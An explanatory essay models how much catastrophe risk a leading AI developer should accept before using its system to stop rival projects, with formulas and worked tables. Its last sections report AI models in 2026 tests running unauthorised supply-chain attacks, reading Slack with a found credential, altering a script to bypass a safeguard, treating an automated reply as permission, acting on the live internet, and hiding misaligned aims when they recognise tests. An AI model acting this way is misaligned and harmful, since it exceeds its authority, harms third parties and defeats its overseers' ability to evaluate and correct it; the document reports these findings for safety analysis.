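# How much risk to accept before using a powerful AI system to stop dangerous AI development, when waiting is also risky

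## The decision: act now, keep validating, or do neither

In a recurring scenario in AI safety research, one developer or government has an AI system that is months ahead of any other project's. It could use that system for a large action that ends or sharply reduces the danger from the other projects. Such an action is called an *intervention* or, in part of the literature, a "pivotal act". But nobody can be sure the system is safe to use. It may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and a misaligned system powerful enough to stop every rival could also do irreversible harm. More months of work would make the system safer, but in that time a rival, perhaps a careless one, may deploy something just as powerful.

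The front-runner has to decide whether to act, how long to keep working before it does, and how much risk of catastrophe to accept at that point. "Catastrophe" here means a disaster from which humanity does not recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, though some writers also count deaths in the billions.

An action counts as an intervention only if it substantially changes the conditions of the race. Publishing a useful safety technique or talking one competitor into slowing down would not qualify. The definition leaves open whether an intervention has to coerce anybody.

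### The quantities

Five quantities describe the front-runner's position.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| q | Residual risk | The probability, after all the alignment work and testing so far, that using the system for the intervention causes a catastrophe |
| r | Rate of risk reduction | The proportional rate, per month, at which validation lowers q |
| λ | Rival hazard | The rate per month at which a rival deploys a system of comparable power first, so that the front-runner loses the choice |
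| c | Rival's catastrophe risk | The probability that a rival's deployment, if it comes first, ends in catastrophe |
| q* | Break-even risk | The value of q at which one more month of validation does as much harm as good |

*Validation* covers both alignment work and testing. Alignment work changes the system and lowers q if it goes well. Testing changes only what people know about the system. A good result lowers q and a bad one raises it, but beforehand the testers should expect no change on average, because any reason to expect q to move in one direction should already be included in their estimate. A month of testing alone can still be worthwhile, because the front-runner can fix the problems it reveals or decide not to act. Using a single rate r for both activities is a convenient but slightly inaccurate simplification.

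Because r is proportional, validation removes the same share of the remaining risk in each period, so the first months reduce risk the most. If half a year of work cuts q from 40 percent to 20, the next half-year cuts it to 10, and the one after that to 5.

The rival hazard λ is the chance per month of an event, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and the resulting probability is a little lower than their sum. For example, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), about 11 percent.

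A constant λ suits a front-runner that cannot see how far its rivals have got. One that can see this will think about its *lead*, the time by which it is ahead of the next project able to do the same thing. If it knows its lead is exactly eight months, it can wait seven without losing anything to rivals, but by month nine it no longer has the choice. Under a constant λ, there is no such deadline, and waiting carries the same risk from rivals each month. Gan's model uses a deadline, with an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leader's closest rival would draw level in roughly twelve months if the leader stopped advancing.

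A rival that arrives first may be careful or lucky enough to avoid disaster, so c can be less than 1. Each month of waiting therefore adds a danger from rivals of roughly λ times c, which may be much smaller than λ.

### Four options

The front-runner can act now, but it cannot reverse that decision. It runs the risk q once, and if the intervention works, the danger from rivals is over.

The front-runner can also keep validating. A month later it faces the same options with a lower q, provided that no rival has got there first. This is an optimal stopping problem, in which the decision-maker at each date either takes the best option available or gives something up to see the next one. A front-runner that waits has not committed to a fixed delay, and it should expect to reconsider whenever it gets a test result or news of a rival.

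Abandoning the intervention makes sense if q stays high whatever the team does, if rivals are likely to be careful, or if the front-runner concludes that it has no right to risk everybody's lives. But abandoning it does nothing to reduce the danger from rivals.

The remaining option is an agreement that makes the intervention unnecessary, such as a merger with the nearest competitor, mutual inspection, or a treaty with an agency to enforce it. The front-runner can negotiate while it keeps validating the system, and even partial success helps, because a rival that slows down lowers λ and one that adopts better safety practices lowers c. But a demonstration impressive enough to persuade rivals to negotiate may also make them race harder. Failure is also hard to recognise, because talks can look hopeful until the day a rival deploys. A front-runner that plans to act "if diplomacy fails" therefore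 needs to decide in advance what would count as failure.

### State risk and transition risk

Suppose a patient has a weak spot in an artery. It may burst in any month, so the total risk grows the longer it goes untreated. An operation would remove the danger, but some patients die during surgery. More scans and rehearsal would make the operation safer, but the artery may burst in the meantime.

The danger from the artery is a *state risk*, which accumulates while one stays in a dangerous situation. The danger from the operation is a *transition risk*, or step risk, which one takes once to leave that situation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. It rejects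 the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play stays healthy, while a patient who declines surgery still has the fatal condition.

A state risk is always some reason to hurry. The encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* explains that a transition risk gives no such general reason, because it depends on whether waiting makes the transition safer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. He put natural state risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year. If there were no other dangers, a year's delay would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added.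 McAleese called his estimates very uncertain, but even if that ratio were a hundred times smaller, natural risks would not justify hurrying.

For the front-runner, the danger from rivals accumulates month by month, like a state risk, because it neither chooses nor knows when a rival will deploy. The rival's deployment carries its own transition risk, c, just as the front-runner's would carry q.

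Gan adds that the front-runner's own model may act against its developers' intentions while they are running it, and has more chances to do so the longer they run it. While a pause in development lasts, it removes the risk of advancing to a stronger model, but the risk from the existing model continues. Much of validation consists of running the system to see what it does, so waiting carries some danger even if no rival makes progress. Comparing q only with the danger from rivals omits this risk.

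### Where the question comes from

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, wrote that if someone could get a powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI) to carry out a pivotal task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, he would take it. AGI is AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. Yudkowsky was answering readers who thought he demanded provable or perfect alignment.

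Accepting even odds of a billion deaths would be reckless if the alternative were ordinary life, but Yudkowsky did not think it was. He expected that two years after the leading actor gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it. If all the powerful actors held back, he thought, they would only postpone the danger unless computer hardware and software stopped improving everywhere. He also thought that no AI system weak enough to be harmless could stop others from destroying the world, and that a misaligned system at a dangerous level of ability would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again.

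On Yudkowsky's premises, c is close to 1, and given enough time some rival is nearly certain to deploy. Doing nothing then kills everyone with a probability near 1, so any q clearly below 1 is an improvement, including 80 percent as well as his 50. Someone who shares every other premise but puts c at 10 percent, and regards the two catastrophes as equally bad, should refuse any intervention with a residual risk above 10 percent. Yudkowsky's figure is shocking mostly because he thinks the alternative is so dangerous, and very little because he is unusually willing to take risks.

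The bar also assumes that the intervention works. If the system behaves as intended but some rivals can still build a dangerous system, the front-runner has taken the risk q and the world still faces part of the danger the intervention was meant to remove.

The fifty percent figure compares acting with never acting, but a front-runner whose residual risk is fifty percent can usually also wait and keep validating. Even when acting at that risk is better than doing nothing, it can be much worse than waiting. Yudkowsky himself thought that a team able to get that far could probably get below 5 percent with only slightly more effort. Suppose the extra effort takes long enough to give a rival a one-in-five chance of deploying first, and that catastrophe is certain if the rival does. With a 5 percent residual risk after the extra effort, waiting carries a total risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24,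 less than half the risk of acting at once. Acting immediately would be the better choice only if the rival's chance of deploying first exceeded about 47 percent.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, focused on timing. His *deployment problem*, also from 2022, is how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own. He compared it to a race through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the racers. He distinguished action risk, the danger of setting off a mine by running too fast, from inaction risk, the danger of going so slowly that a less careful racer sets one off.

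Karnofsky considered an imaginary company, Magma, which could develop world-changing AI within a year and had six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy similar AI. Under Yudkowsky's premises, a developer can do little besides take one decisive action, but Magma could do much more in that time: guard its models against theft, strike deals with competitors, share safety techniques, support an international monitoring body, and strengthen the world's defences with whatever systems it had good reason to trust. Karnofsky could imagine a case for running a real risk of deploying a catastrophically misaligned system because others were about to deploy theirs, but only as a last resort. He wanted a high bar for that judgement, though he gave no figure, because any actor is prone to believe that the world is better off if it goes first. In theory, he wrote, a developer should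 deploy when the risks of holding back exceed the risks of going ahead, but he stressed how hard it is to assess either.

By 2026, proposals to regulate the pace of AI development faced the same dilemma. Gan, an economist, treats these proposals as two promises, a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and a deadline that represents the lead over a rival, and shows that they may be incompatible. Whether they are depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. This quantity is the counterpart of r, and nobody has measured it. In Gan's numerical scenario, a regulator can keep both promises only if the productivity of safety research is at least 57 percent of the value Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. If it is lower, the regulator must give up one promise, however the laboratory divides its computing power.

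### What would count as an answer

No single risk threshold suits every situation. A fixed rule, such as acting only once q is below 1 percent, does have the advantage that a board or a minister can apply it and outsiders can hold them to it. But if no rival will appear for a decade, a front-runner that stops validating at 1 percent misses the chance to make its system safer when waiting adds almost no risk. If a reckless rival is a week away, insisting on 1 percent may mean accepting a much larger risk from the rival's system.

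A rule for finding the number works in both cases. It uses r, λ and c to calculate q*, the point at which a month's fall in the residual risk just offsets a month's exposure to rivals. Such a rule is usually based on *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Comparing probabilities is enough if the front-runner's catastrophe and the rival's are equally bad, but otherwise someone has to decide whose losses count. *Person-affecting* views count only the interests of people who exist regardless of the choice, while *impersonal* views also count the value of people who might exist later. On an impersonal view, the gap between a billion deaths and the death of everyone can be enormous, which is one reason to be careful with a threshold that Yudkowsky stated in billions. The rule may also need a term for *option value*, the extra value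 of a choice that leaves room to act on what one learns later. Both an intervention and a rival deploying first use up that room.

A company may also have reason to refuse the trade. A *precautionary rule* forbids or restricts an act that could be catastrophic, even when its expected value is favourable. Someone who holds such a rule can deny that any calculation entitles a company to risk other people's lives. Others object to the plan itself. Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that aiming to carry out such a plan harms the institutions that adopt that aim, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to respond to a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. Anyone who refuses on either ground still has to say what should be done about the rivals, because refusing does not by itself lower λ or c.

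## Calculating the residual risk at which waiting stops paying

The simplest published model of this decision includes no rival AI developer. Binder (2021) asked when humanity should deploy a superintelligence that will remove every other threat to its survival if it is aligned, and will kill everyone if it is not. Until deployment, people face a constant chance per year, h, of extinction from something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Deployment carries a one-time risk, q, that the system is misaligned. Binder counted only the probability that humanity survives, so how well people live while they wait makes no difference.

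Bostrom, who describes the model as minimalist, gives its answer in words: the best moment comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The derivation is short. The probability of surviving until time t is e^(−ht), and the probability that deployment then goes well is 1 − q(t). Humanity wants the largest possible product of the two:

e^(−ht) · (1 − q(t))

Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at the proportional rate h and increases the second, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the second grows at a proportional rate above h.

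The improvement that counts here is the growth in the chance of success, which is easy to confuse with the fall in risk. When q drops from 2 percent to 1, the risk has halved, but the chance of success has risen only from 98 percent to 99. If q falls at the proportional rate r, it loses rq per year, and the chance of success grows at the proportional rate rq/(1 − q). Setting that equal to h gives rq = h(1 − q), and therefore

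q* = h / (h + r)

Binder calculated q* for two cases, both with r at 10 percent a year. With a background extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year, q* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. With a rate of 1 percent a year, q* is about 9 percent. The second case represents a government that fears nuclear war and cares about its own survival, which is in more danger than that of the species. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept.

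Binder concluded from the gap between the two thresholds that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger. This is true only if, without the technique, somebody would have stopped a government or changed its mind before it deployed, and the model includes neither possibility. Suppose the technique cuts q from 12 percent to 5 percent. A government with a threshold of 9 percent will now deploy, although humanity would do better to wait for 1 percent. Without the technique, q would have fallen to 9 percent about three years later and the same government would have deployed then, which is worse than deploying at 5 percent.

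Two other features of the model also apply to the front-runner's problem. The starting level of risk affects how long people have to wait, but not q*. And if the background rate never drops below some positive level, even a very dangerous deployment is better than never deploying, as it is on Yudkowsky's premises.

### Adding a rival

For the front-runner, the main danger of waiting is that a rival deploys first. Binder's model cannot represent this properly because its background threat is always fatal, whereas a rival's deployment may not be (c can be below 1). Most models that do include rivals are designed for other questions. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to deploy AGI, where more time spent on research improves safety with diminishing returns, but it leaves the best deployment date to future work.

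The extension below is new here and has no published source. It keeps Binder's falling risk and replaces the background extinction rate with the rival hazard λ and the rival's catastrophe risk c. If the front-runner plans to act at month t, the total probability of catastrophe is

e^(−λt) · q(t) + (1 − e^(−λt)) · c, where q(t) = q0 · e^(−rt)

The factor e^(−λt) is the probability that no rival has deployed by month t. In that case the front-runner acts as planned and runs the residual risk q(t), which has fallen from q0 at the rate r. The factor 1 − e^(−λt) is the probability that a rival has deployed first, in which case the front-runner never acts and the world runs the risk c.

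To find the best month, consider a front-runner that has reached a residual risk of q with no rival in sight. Another month of validation would lower q by about rq. During that month, though, a rival deploys with probability λ, and the world then faces c where it would have faced q. The expected cost of the month is λ(c − q). (The rough figure of λ times c for a month's danger from rivals is therefore a little high, because a rival that deploys first also spares the world the front-runner's own risk.) The gain and the cost are equal when rq = λ(c − q), so

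q* = λc / (r + λ)

Setting the derivative of the total risk to zero gives the same answer. Another month of waiting lowers the total risk while the residual risk is above q* and raises it once the residual risk is below q*, so the total risk has a single minimum.

The formula multiplies c by the fraction λ/(r + λ), which depends on how fast rivals move relative to validation. If the two rates are equal, the front-runner should accept a risk half as large as the rival's catastrophe risk. If validation is four times as fast, it should accept a risk one fifth as large. As r approaches zero, q* approaches c, because waiting barely reduces the risk. As λ approaches zero, so does q*. If a rival's deployment is certain to end in catastrophe, c is 1 and the formula becomes Binder's, with λ in place of h.

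Since the fraction is always below 1, q* is always below c, so the front-runner should never act while q exceeds c. This holds regardless of the formula, because acting now leads to a catastrophe with probability q, while letting rivals act instead leads to one with probability at most c. A front-runner with a residual risk of 50 percent should therefore let a rival with a 40 percent risk go first, even if the rival is a week away, though few companies or governments seem likely to do so.

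The reverse does not hold. "Our system is safer than theirs" is not enough to justify going ahead because, like Yudkowsky's fifty percent, it compares acting only with never acting.

### A worked example

Suppose the front-runner's residual risk, q, is 30 percent today and validation lowers it at a continuous rate of 20 percent a month. After one month q is 30 × e^(−0.2), or 24.6 percent, and it halves about every three and a half months. The rival hazard is also continuous, at 5 percent a month, so a rival would take 20 months on average to deploy. A rival's deployment would have a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. All four values are illustrative.

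| Quantity | Starting value |
|---|---|
| Residual risk today, q0 | 30% |
| Rate of risk reduction, r | 20% a month |
| Rival hazard, λ | 5% a month |
| Rival's catastrophe risk, c | 40% |

The break-even risk is 0.05 × 0.40 / 0.25, or 8 percent. The front-runner reaches it after ln(30/8)/0.2, or 6.6 months. The total risk of planning to act at that point is 17 percent, compared with 30 percent for acting at once and 40 percent for never acting.

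| Front-runner plans to act after | Its residual risk then | Chance that a rival has already deployed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 months | 16% | 14% | 20% |
| 6.6 months | 8% | 28% | 17% |
| 9 months | 5% | 36% | 18% |
| 12 months | 3% | 45% | 20% |
| 24 months | 0.2% | 70% | 28% |
| Never | – | 100% in the end | 40% |

On the first day, waiting is clearly better. Validation removes risk at a rate of 6 percentage points a month, while exposure to rivals adds only half a point, because a rival's deployment would be only slightly more dangerous than the front-runner's own. By the time q has fallen to 8 percent, the two rates are equal, at 1.6 points a month. After a year, validation removes about half a point a month and exposure adds almost two.

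The total risk of 17 percent is more than twice the residual risk of 8 percent at which the front-runner acts. About 6 of the 17 points come from its own system and the other 11 from the possibility that a rival deploys during the wait, so judging the plan by the risk at launch alone misses most of the danger. If the front-runner waited two years, its own system would be almost harmless at launch, but the total risk would be nearly as high as if it had acted on the first day.

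The total risk changes little near its minimum. Any plan to act between four and a half and nine and a half months comes within one percentage point of the best one, so it matters little whether a team validates for six months or eight. Acting at three months and acting at twelve both give about 20 percent. Whether to wait at all matters more in this example, since the first three months reduce the total by 10 points and the rest of the optimal wait reduces it by only 3 more. Acting 6.6 months too early raises the total by 13 points, compared with 3 points for acting 6.6 months too late.

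### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one starting value at a time and lets the front-runner adjust its plan.

| Change | Break-even risk q* | Months of validation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6.6 | 17% |
| λ halved to 2.5% a month | 4.4% | 9.5 | 12% |
| λ doubled to 10% a month | 13% | 4.1 | 22% |
| r doubled to 40% a month | 4.4% | 4.8 | 12% |
| r halved to 10% a month | 13% | 8.1 | 22% |
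| c halved to 20% | 4% | 10.1 | 10% |
| c doubled to 80% | 16% | 3.1 | 25% |
| q0 doubled to 60% | 8% | 10.1 | 21% |

Halving the rival hazard and doubling the speed of validation each cut the total risk from 17 percent to 12 percent, because λ and r affect the total only through their ratio. The front-runner can use this to compare spending on safety research with spending on diplomacy. A deal that makes rivals half as likely to deploy in any month lowers the total risk as much as a research breakthrough that doubles r, even if the race continues. In this example, a deal that halves c lowers it more than either. It would also remove the case for acting at once, since acting at a 30 percent risk would then be more dangerous than leaving everything to rivals.

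The best number of months to spend on validation is less predictable, because it first rises and then falls as safety progress gets faster. Bostrom, whose models weigh AI risk against the deaths that superintelligence could prevent, found that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, since fast progress soon makes the system safe enough and slow progress means there is little to gain by waiting. In the example here, the front-runner should likewise act immediately and accept the full 30 percent risk if r is below about 1.7 percent a month. The best delay is longest, at a little over eight months, when r is about 7 percent a month, and falls to less than three months if r reaches 100 percent.

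Launching early when progress is slow makes sense only if the front-runner's starting risk is lower than the rival's. If q0 is 60 percent and c is still 40 percent, slow progress delays the launch instead, because the front-runner must first get its risk below 40 percent. If validation achieves nothing, the front-runner should never act. Bostrom's model has a similar exception for systems that start out extremely dangerous and hardly improve.

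A front-runner has to recalculate q* when the inputs change. Suppose it announces a threshold of 8 percent, but validation then lowers q by only 5 percent a month. It will need 26 months to reach 8 percent, and the total risk of sticking to the plan is 31 percent, slightly worse than acting on the first day. The right threshold at the slower rate is 20 percent, which it would reach after about eight months, for a total risk of 27 percent. Slower progress is a reason to accept more risk, which is an uncomfortable rule for a team under pressure to launch.

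### How realistic are the starting values?

Published judgments about comparable quantities do not settle any of the inputs, but they show whether the example is plausible. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan fitted a rate at which safety research using the usual 5 percent of a laboratory's computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. With all computing power devoted to safety, the hazard halves every 2.9 months. These rates correspond to an r of about 9 percent and 24 percent a month, though the comparison is loose because they apply to a hazard rather than a single launch risk. The example's 20 percent therefore describes a front-runner that has moved most of its resources to validation. At 9 percent, q* would be 15 percent and the total risk 23 percent.

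*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's set of proposals for American regulation, gives a worked example with much higher risks. In it, full-speed development up to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and a system of outside risk assessments reduces that to about 40 percent. The group stresses that it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. Its figures cover a year and a half of work by several companies, so neither is a direct estimate of c. But someone who expected a careless rival's deployment to be as dangerous as the full-speed case would set c at 75 percent. The front-runner should then act at a residual risk of 15 percent, after three and a half months, and the total risk would be 25 percent.

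The 6.6 months of validation look feasible under some estimates of the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in raw capabilities at four to eight months. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by how much political will they need. In Plan C, a leading company has a lead of two to nine months and uses it to work on misalignment. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, which is more than the front-runner in the example would want to use.

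However, a front-runner that knew its lead exactly would not need q*, because it could wait until the lead was nearly over. It would act at a residual risk of 13 percent with a four-month lead, or 6 percent with an eight-month lead, and would face no added risk from the rival. Both figures are lower than the 17 percent total risk in the main example, where the rival takes 20 months on average. Most of the risk in that example comes from not knowing when the rival will deploy, so good intelligence about its progress could help more than a much longer but uncertain lead.

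### An intervention that may fail

So far the intervention has always ended the danger from rivals unless it caused a catastrophe. Suppose instead that it works only half the time. In the other half the system behaves as intended and does no harm, but a rival's project survives, the front-runner gets no second attempt, and the world is left with the risk c. Acting at a residual risk of q now leads to catastrophe with probability

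q + (1 − q) × ½ × c

In the example, the total risk of acting is 0.2 + 0.8q. Acting at once, with q at 30 percent, gives a total risk of 44 percent, which is worse than never acting. The highest residual risk at which acting beats never acting falls from 40 percent to 25 percent. Because λ and r have not changed, the break-even risk q* is still a fifth of that maximum, so it falls from 8 percent to 5 percent. The front-runner needs nine months of validation to reduce its residual risk to that level.

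| Plan | Intervention always works | Works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 30% | 44% |
| Act at the break-even risk | 17% | 30% |
| Never act | 40% | 40% |

For any probability s that the intervention works, given that it causes no catastrophe, the general formula is

q* = λ/(r + λ) × sc / (1 − (1 − s)c)

An unreliable intervention provides less safety for the same risk, so the front-runner should accept less risk to use it. Anyone unsure whether the plan would work therefore has to include that doubt when calculating the acceptable risk. The doubt also weakens the case for intervening at all. Even with the best timing, the half-reliable intervention improves on never acting by only 10 points, compared with 23 for the reliable one.

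How a chance of failure affects the break-even risk depends on whether the attempt fails before or after anyone runs the risk q. Binder remarked that if an attempt to build the superintelligence might simply fail, and failure does little harm, the chance of failure does not affect whether to try. This is consistent with the result above, because a failed attempt in Binder's case produces no superintelligence, so nobody runs the risk q. If the front-runner's intervention fails half the time in that way, perhaps because an outsider blocks the system before it does anything, the break-even risk stays at 8 percent. It drops to 5 percent if the intervention instead fails half the time because a rival's backup site survives after the system has carried out the whole operation, with all the risk that involves. This second kind of failure seems much more likely against determined opponents, and it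 may also do harm, since a rival that survives an attack has every reason to hurry.

### What the model leaves out

The model has a single rival, but it can also represent several rivals that work independently. Their hazards add up to λ, and c becomes the average of their catastrophe risks, weighted by how likely each is to deploy first. A careful rival with a hazard of 3 percent a month and a catastrophe risk of 20 percent, together with a reckless one at 2 percent a month and 70 percent, gives the example's λ of 5 percent a month and c of 40 percent.

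The formula does not account for how rivals respond to the front-runner and to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. When one of them adopts the slower pace that would be best for all, the others slow down only part of the way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. In the cautious pattern it describes, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety or the other firm catches up, while the firm behind always races. If real rivals behave like that follower, waiting by the front-runner does not lower λ, so it is reasonable to treat λ as fixed. If they would slow down in response, following the formula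 would lead the front-runner to act too early.

The total includes only catastrophes and weights them all equally. A government that regards even a rival's safe success as a loss will in effect use a higher c and accept more risk.

The model also assumes that the front-runner knows in advance how its residual risk will fall and learns nothing along the way, so the best plan can be a fixed launch date. Bostrom built another version with test results, in which the decision-maker starts out considering seven values for the system's true risk, between 1 and 99 percent, equally likely. It runs a new test whenever safety work has cut the true risk by another 20 percent, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The best plan is then a policy of launching early if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. The decision-maker can hardly distinguish a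 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one using these tests, but they still improve the expected outcome.

The rates are also unlikely to stay constant. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after researchers get access to the finished system, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, and much less after that. If r in the example dropped from 20 percent a month to 5 after half a year, q* would jump from 8 percent to 20. The front-runner's residual risk would by then be 9 percent, so it should act immediately. An increase in r is harder to handle. A front-runner that weighs only the benefits and drawbacks of waiting one more month can end up acting just before progress speeds up, so one that expects better testing tools soon has to compare whole plans. Validation may also be unable to remove some of the risk, in which case q never gets near zero.

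The total also omits the danger from running the system during validation. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan includes it in a version of Binder's and Bostrom's condition. A month's pause is worth taking if the protection it adds, multiplied by all the hazard still ahead, exceeds the hazard of standing still with the current model. In his scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, a pause with the usual share of safety research stops paying at month 15.9, because the model is by then dangerous to keep and little of the development it could protect remains. The same cost fits into the break-even formula. If running the system during validation adds a hazard of μ a month, then

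q* = (λc + μ) / (r + λ + μ)

With μ at half a percent a month, the example's break-even risk rises from 8 percent to about 10.

The formula also assumes that λ, r and c are known, and the flatness of the curve around 6.6 months does not protect against errors in these values. Suppose the front-runner believes that λ is 5 percent a month when it is 20 percent. It validates for 6.6 months as planned, by which time there is a 73 percent chance that a rival has deployed first. The total risk is 31 percent, slightly higher than if it had acted on the first day. Had it known the true rate, it would have acted after two months, at a residual risk of 20 percent, and the total risk would have been 27 percent.

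## Estimating the residual risk and how fast validation lowers it

The front-runner can run, inspect and test its own system as often as it likes, so it should know more about q and r than about λ and c, which depend on rivals. But nobody can measure q or r for an action as large as the intervention. Tests can put an upper limit on the probability of some kinds of failure, but the rest of the estimate has to come from arguments about how the system works and the judgement of people who study it.

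### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the front-runner tests its system in n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate per trial is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the failure rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5 percent, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on p.

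A bound of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure. A bound of 8 percent, the break-even risk in the running example, takes only 36, and a bound of one in a million takes three million. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The trials have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If testers build 300 trials by varying the details of ten scenarios, and the system behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, they have only ten independent trials and the bound is 26 percent.

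The trials also have to be run on the same system. When testers find a failure and engineers retrain the system to remove it, the earlier trials were run on a different system, and strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. The team can argue that the retraining left everything else intact, but the 300 earlier trials do not support that judgement.

### Why the bound does not carry over to the intervention

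A trial usually covers one task, while an intervention may consist of many. Suppose it takes 100 tasks, each as risky as a trial, and any failure would be catastrophic. A bound of 1 percent per task allows a 63 percent chance of catastrophe overall. To bound the risk of the whole operation at 1 percent, the front-runner would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Most failures would be less serious than that, but testers could justify running fewer trials only if they knew which ones.

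Trials also differ from actual use because they cannot include the real defences of rival projects, the real reactions of their governments, or a real opportunity to take control of the world's computing power. So a system that behaves well in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside, has done so without having much to gain from behaving badly.

The system may also recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A misaligned system that wants its makers' trust has good reason to behave well whenever it thinks they are checking. Suppose that the front-runner's whole starting risk of 30 percent comes from the possibility that its system is hiding its aims in this way. Suppose also that such a system would reveal its aims in any test it failed to recognise, and that an aligned system would pass every test. How much 300 clean trials lower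 the risk then depends on how many of them a misaligned system would recognise as tests.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a misaligned system passes all 300 | Residual risk after 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 99% | 5% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 74% | 24% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% |

A single test would expose the system, but only if the system mistook it for real use. Making a few tests more realistic can therefore help more than running thousands of ordinary ones. Even this table is optimistic about testing, because a patient system might pass up small opportunities, in tests or in real use, and wait for one as large as the intervention.

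### Test results from 2026

Evaluators have published unusually detailed results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation built from the company's own coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times in 54,218 tasks, or about once in every 1,600, against 73 flags for Sol. In one flagged case Astra used a credential it had found to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a script to get around a safeguard.

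The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found the opposite ranking in a different setting. It gave the models a security test in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked targets outside the test's scope with supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, Sol in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The models ran without the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. AISI then stated in the instructions that the test covered only certain local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

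Both results can be right, because OpenAI's simulation consists mostly of ordinary programming work, while AISI's test gave the model a hacking task and tempting targets nearby. Neither failure rate is the probability of a catastrophe, and using them as estimates of q would give numbers that differ by a factor of several hundred. An intervention against rival AI projects would probably be more like AISI's test, since the system would have to attack some computers and leave others alone.

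The two tests give r opposite signs. From Sol to Astra, serious flags in the coding simulation fell by half, while the rate of supply-chain attacks more than quadrupled. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so this comparison mixes the effects of safety work and greater ability. A front-runner that kept improving its system while validating it would also have trouble separating the two effects.

In the AISI tests, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A plan that relies on the system to check with its operators before any drastic step would have to rule out such misunderstandings, whether genuine or self-serving.

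Evaluation awareness weakens all of these findings. Astra mentioned much more often than Sol did that it might be in a test, according to the AI news site Transformer, and it may have suspected this even more often than it said, because it puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. AISI also considered awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results. This awareness could bias AISI's results in either direction, since a model that suspects a simulation may behave well to pass, or attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

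Hiding a test from the system is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which OpenClaw, an AI agent in a sandbox, identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research, even though AISI had taken countermeasures beforehand. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score on such a test may not measure the intended ability.

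Using real systems as targets would make a test realistic but also dangerous. AISI discovered this danger by accident when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these actions came close to causing a catastrophe, but they show that the hazard of running a system during validation, μ in the extended formula, is real.

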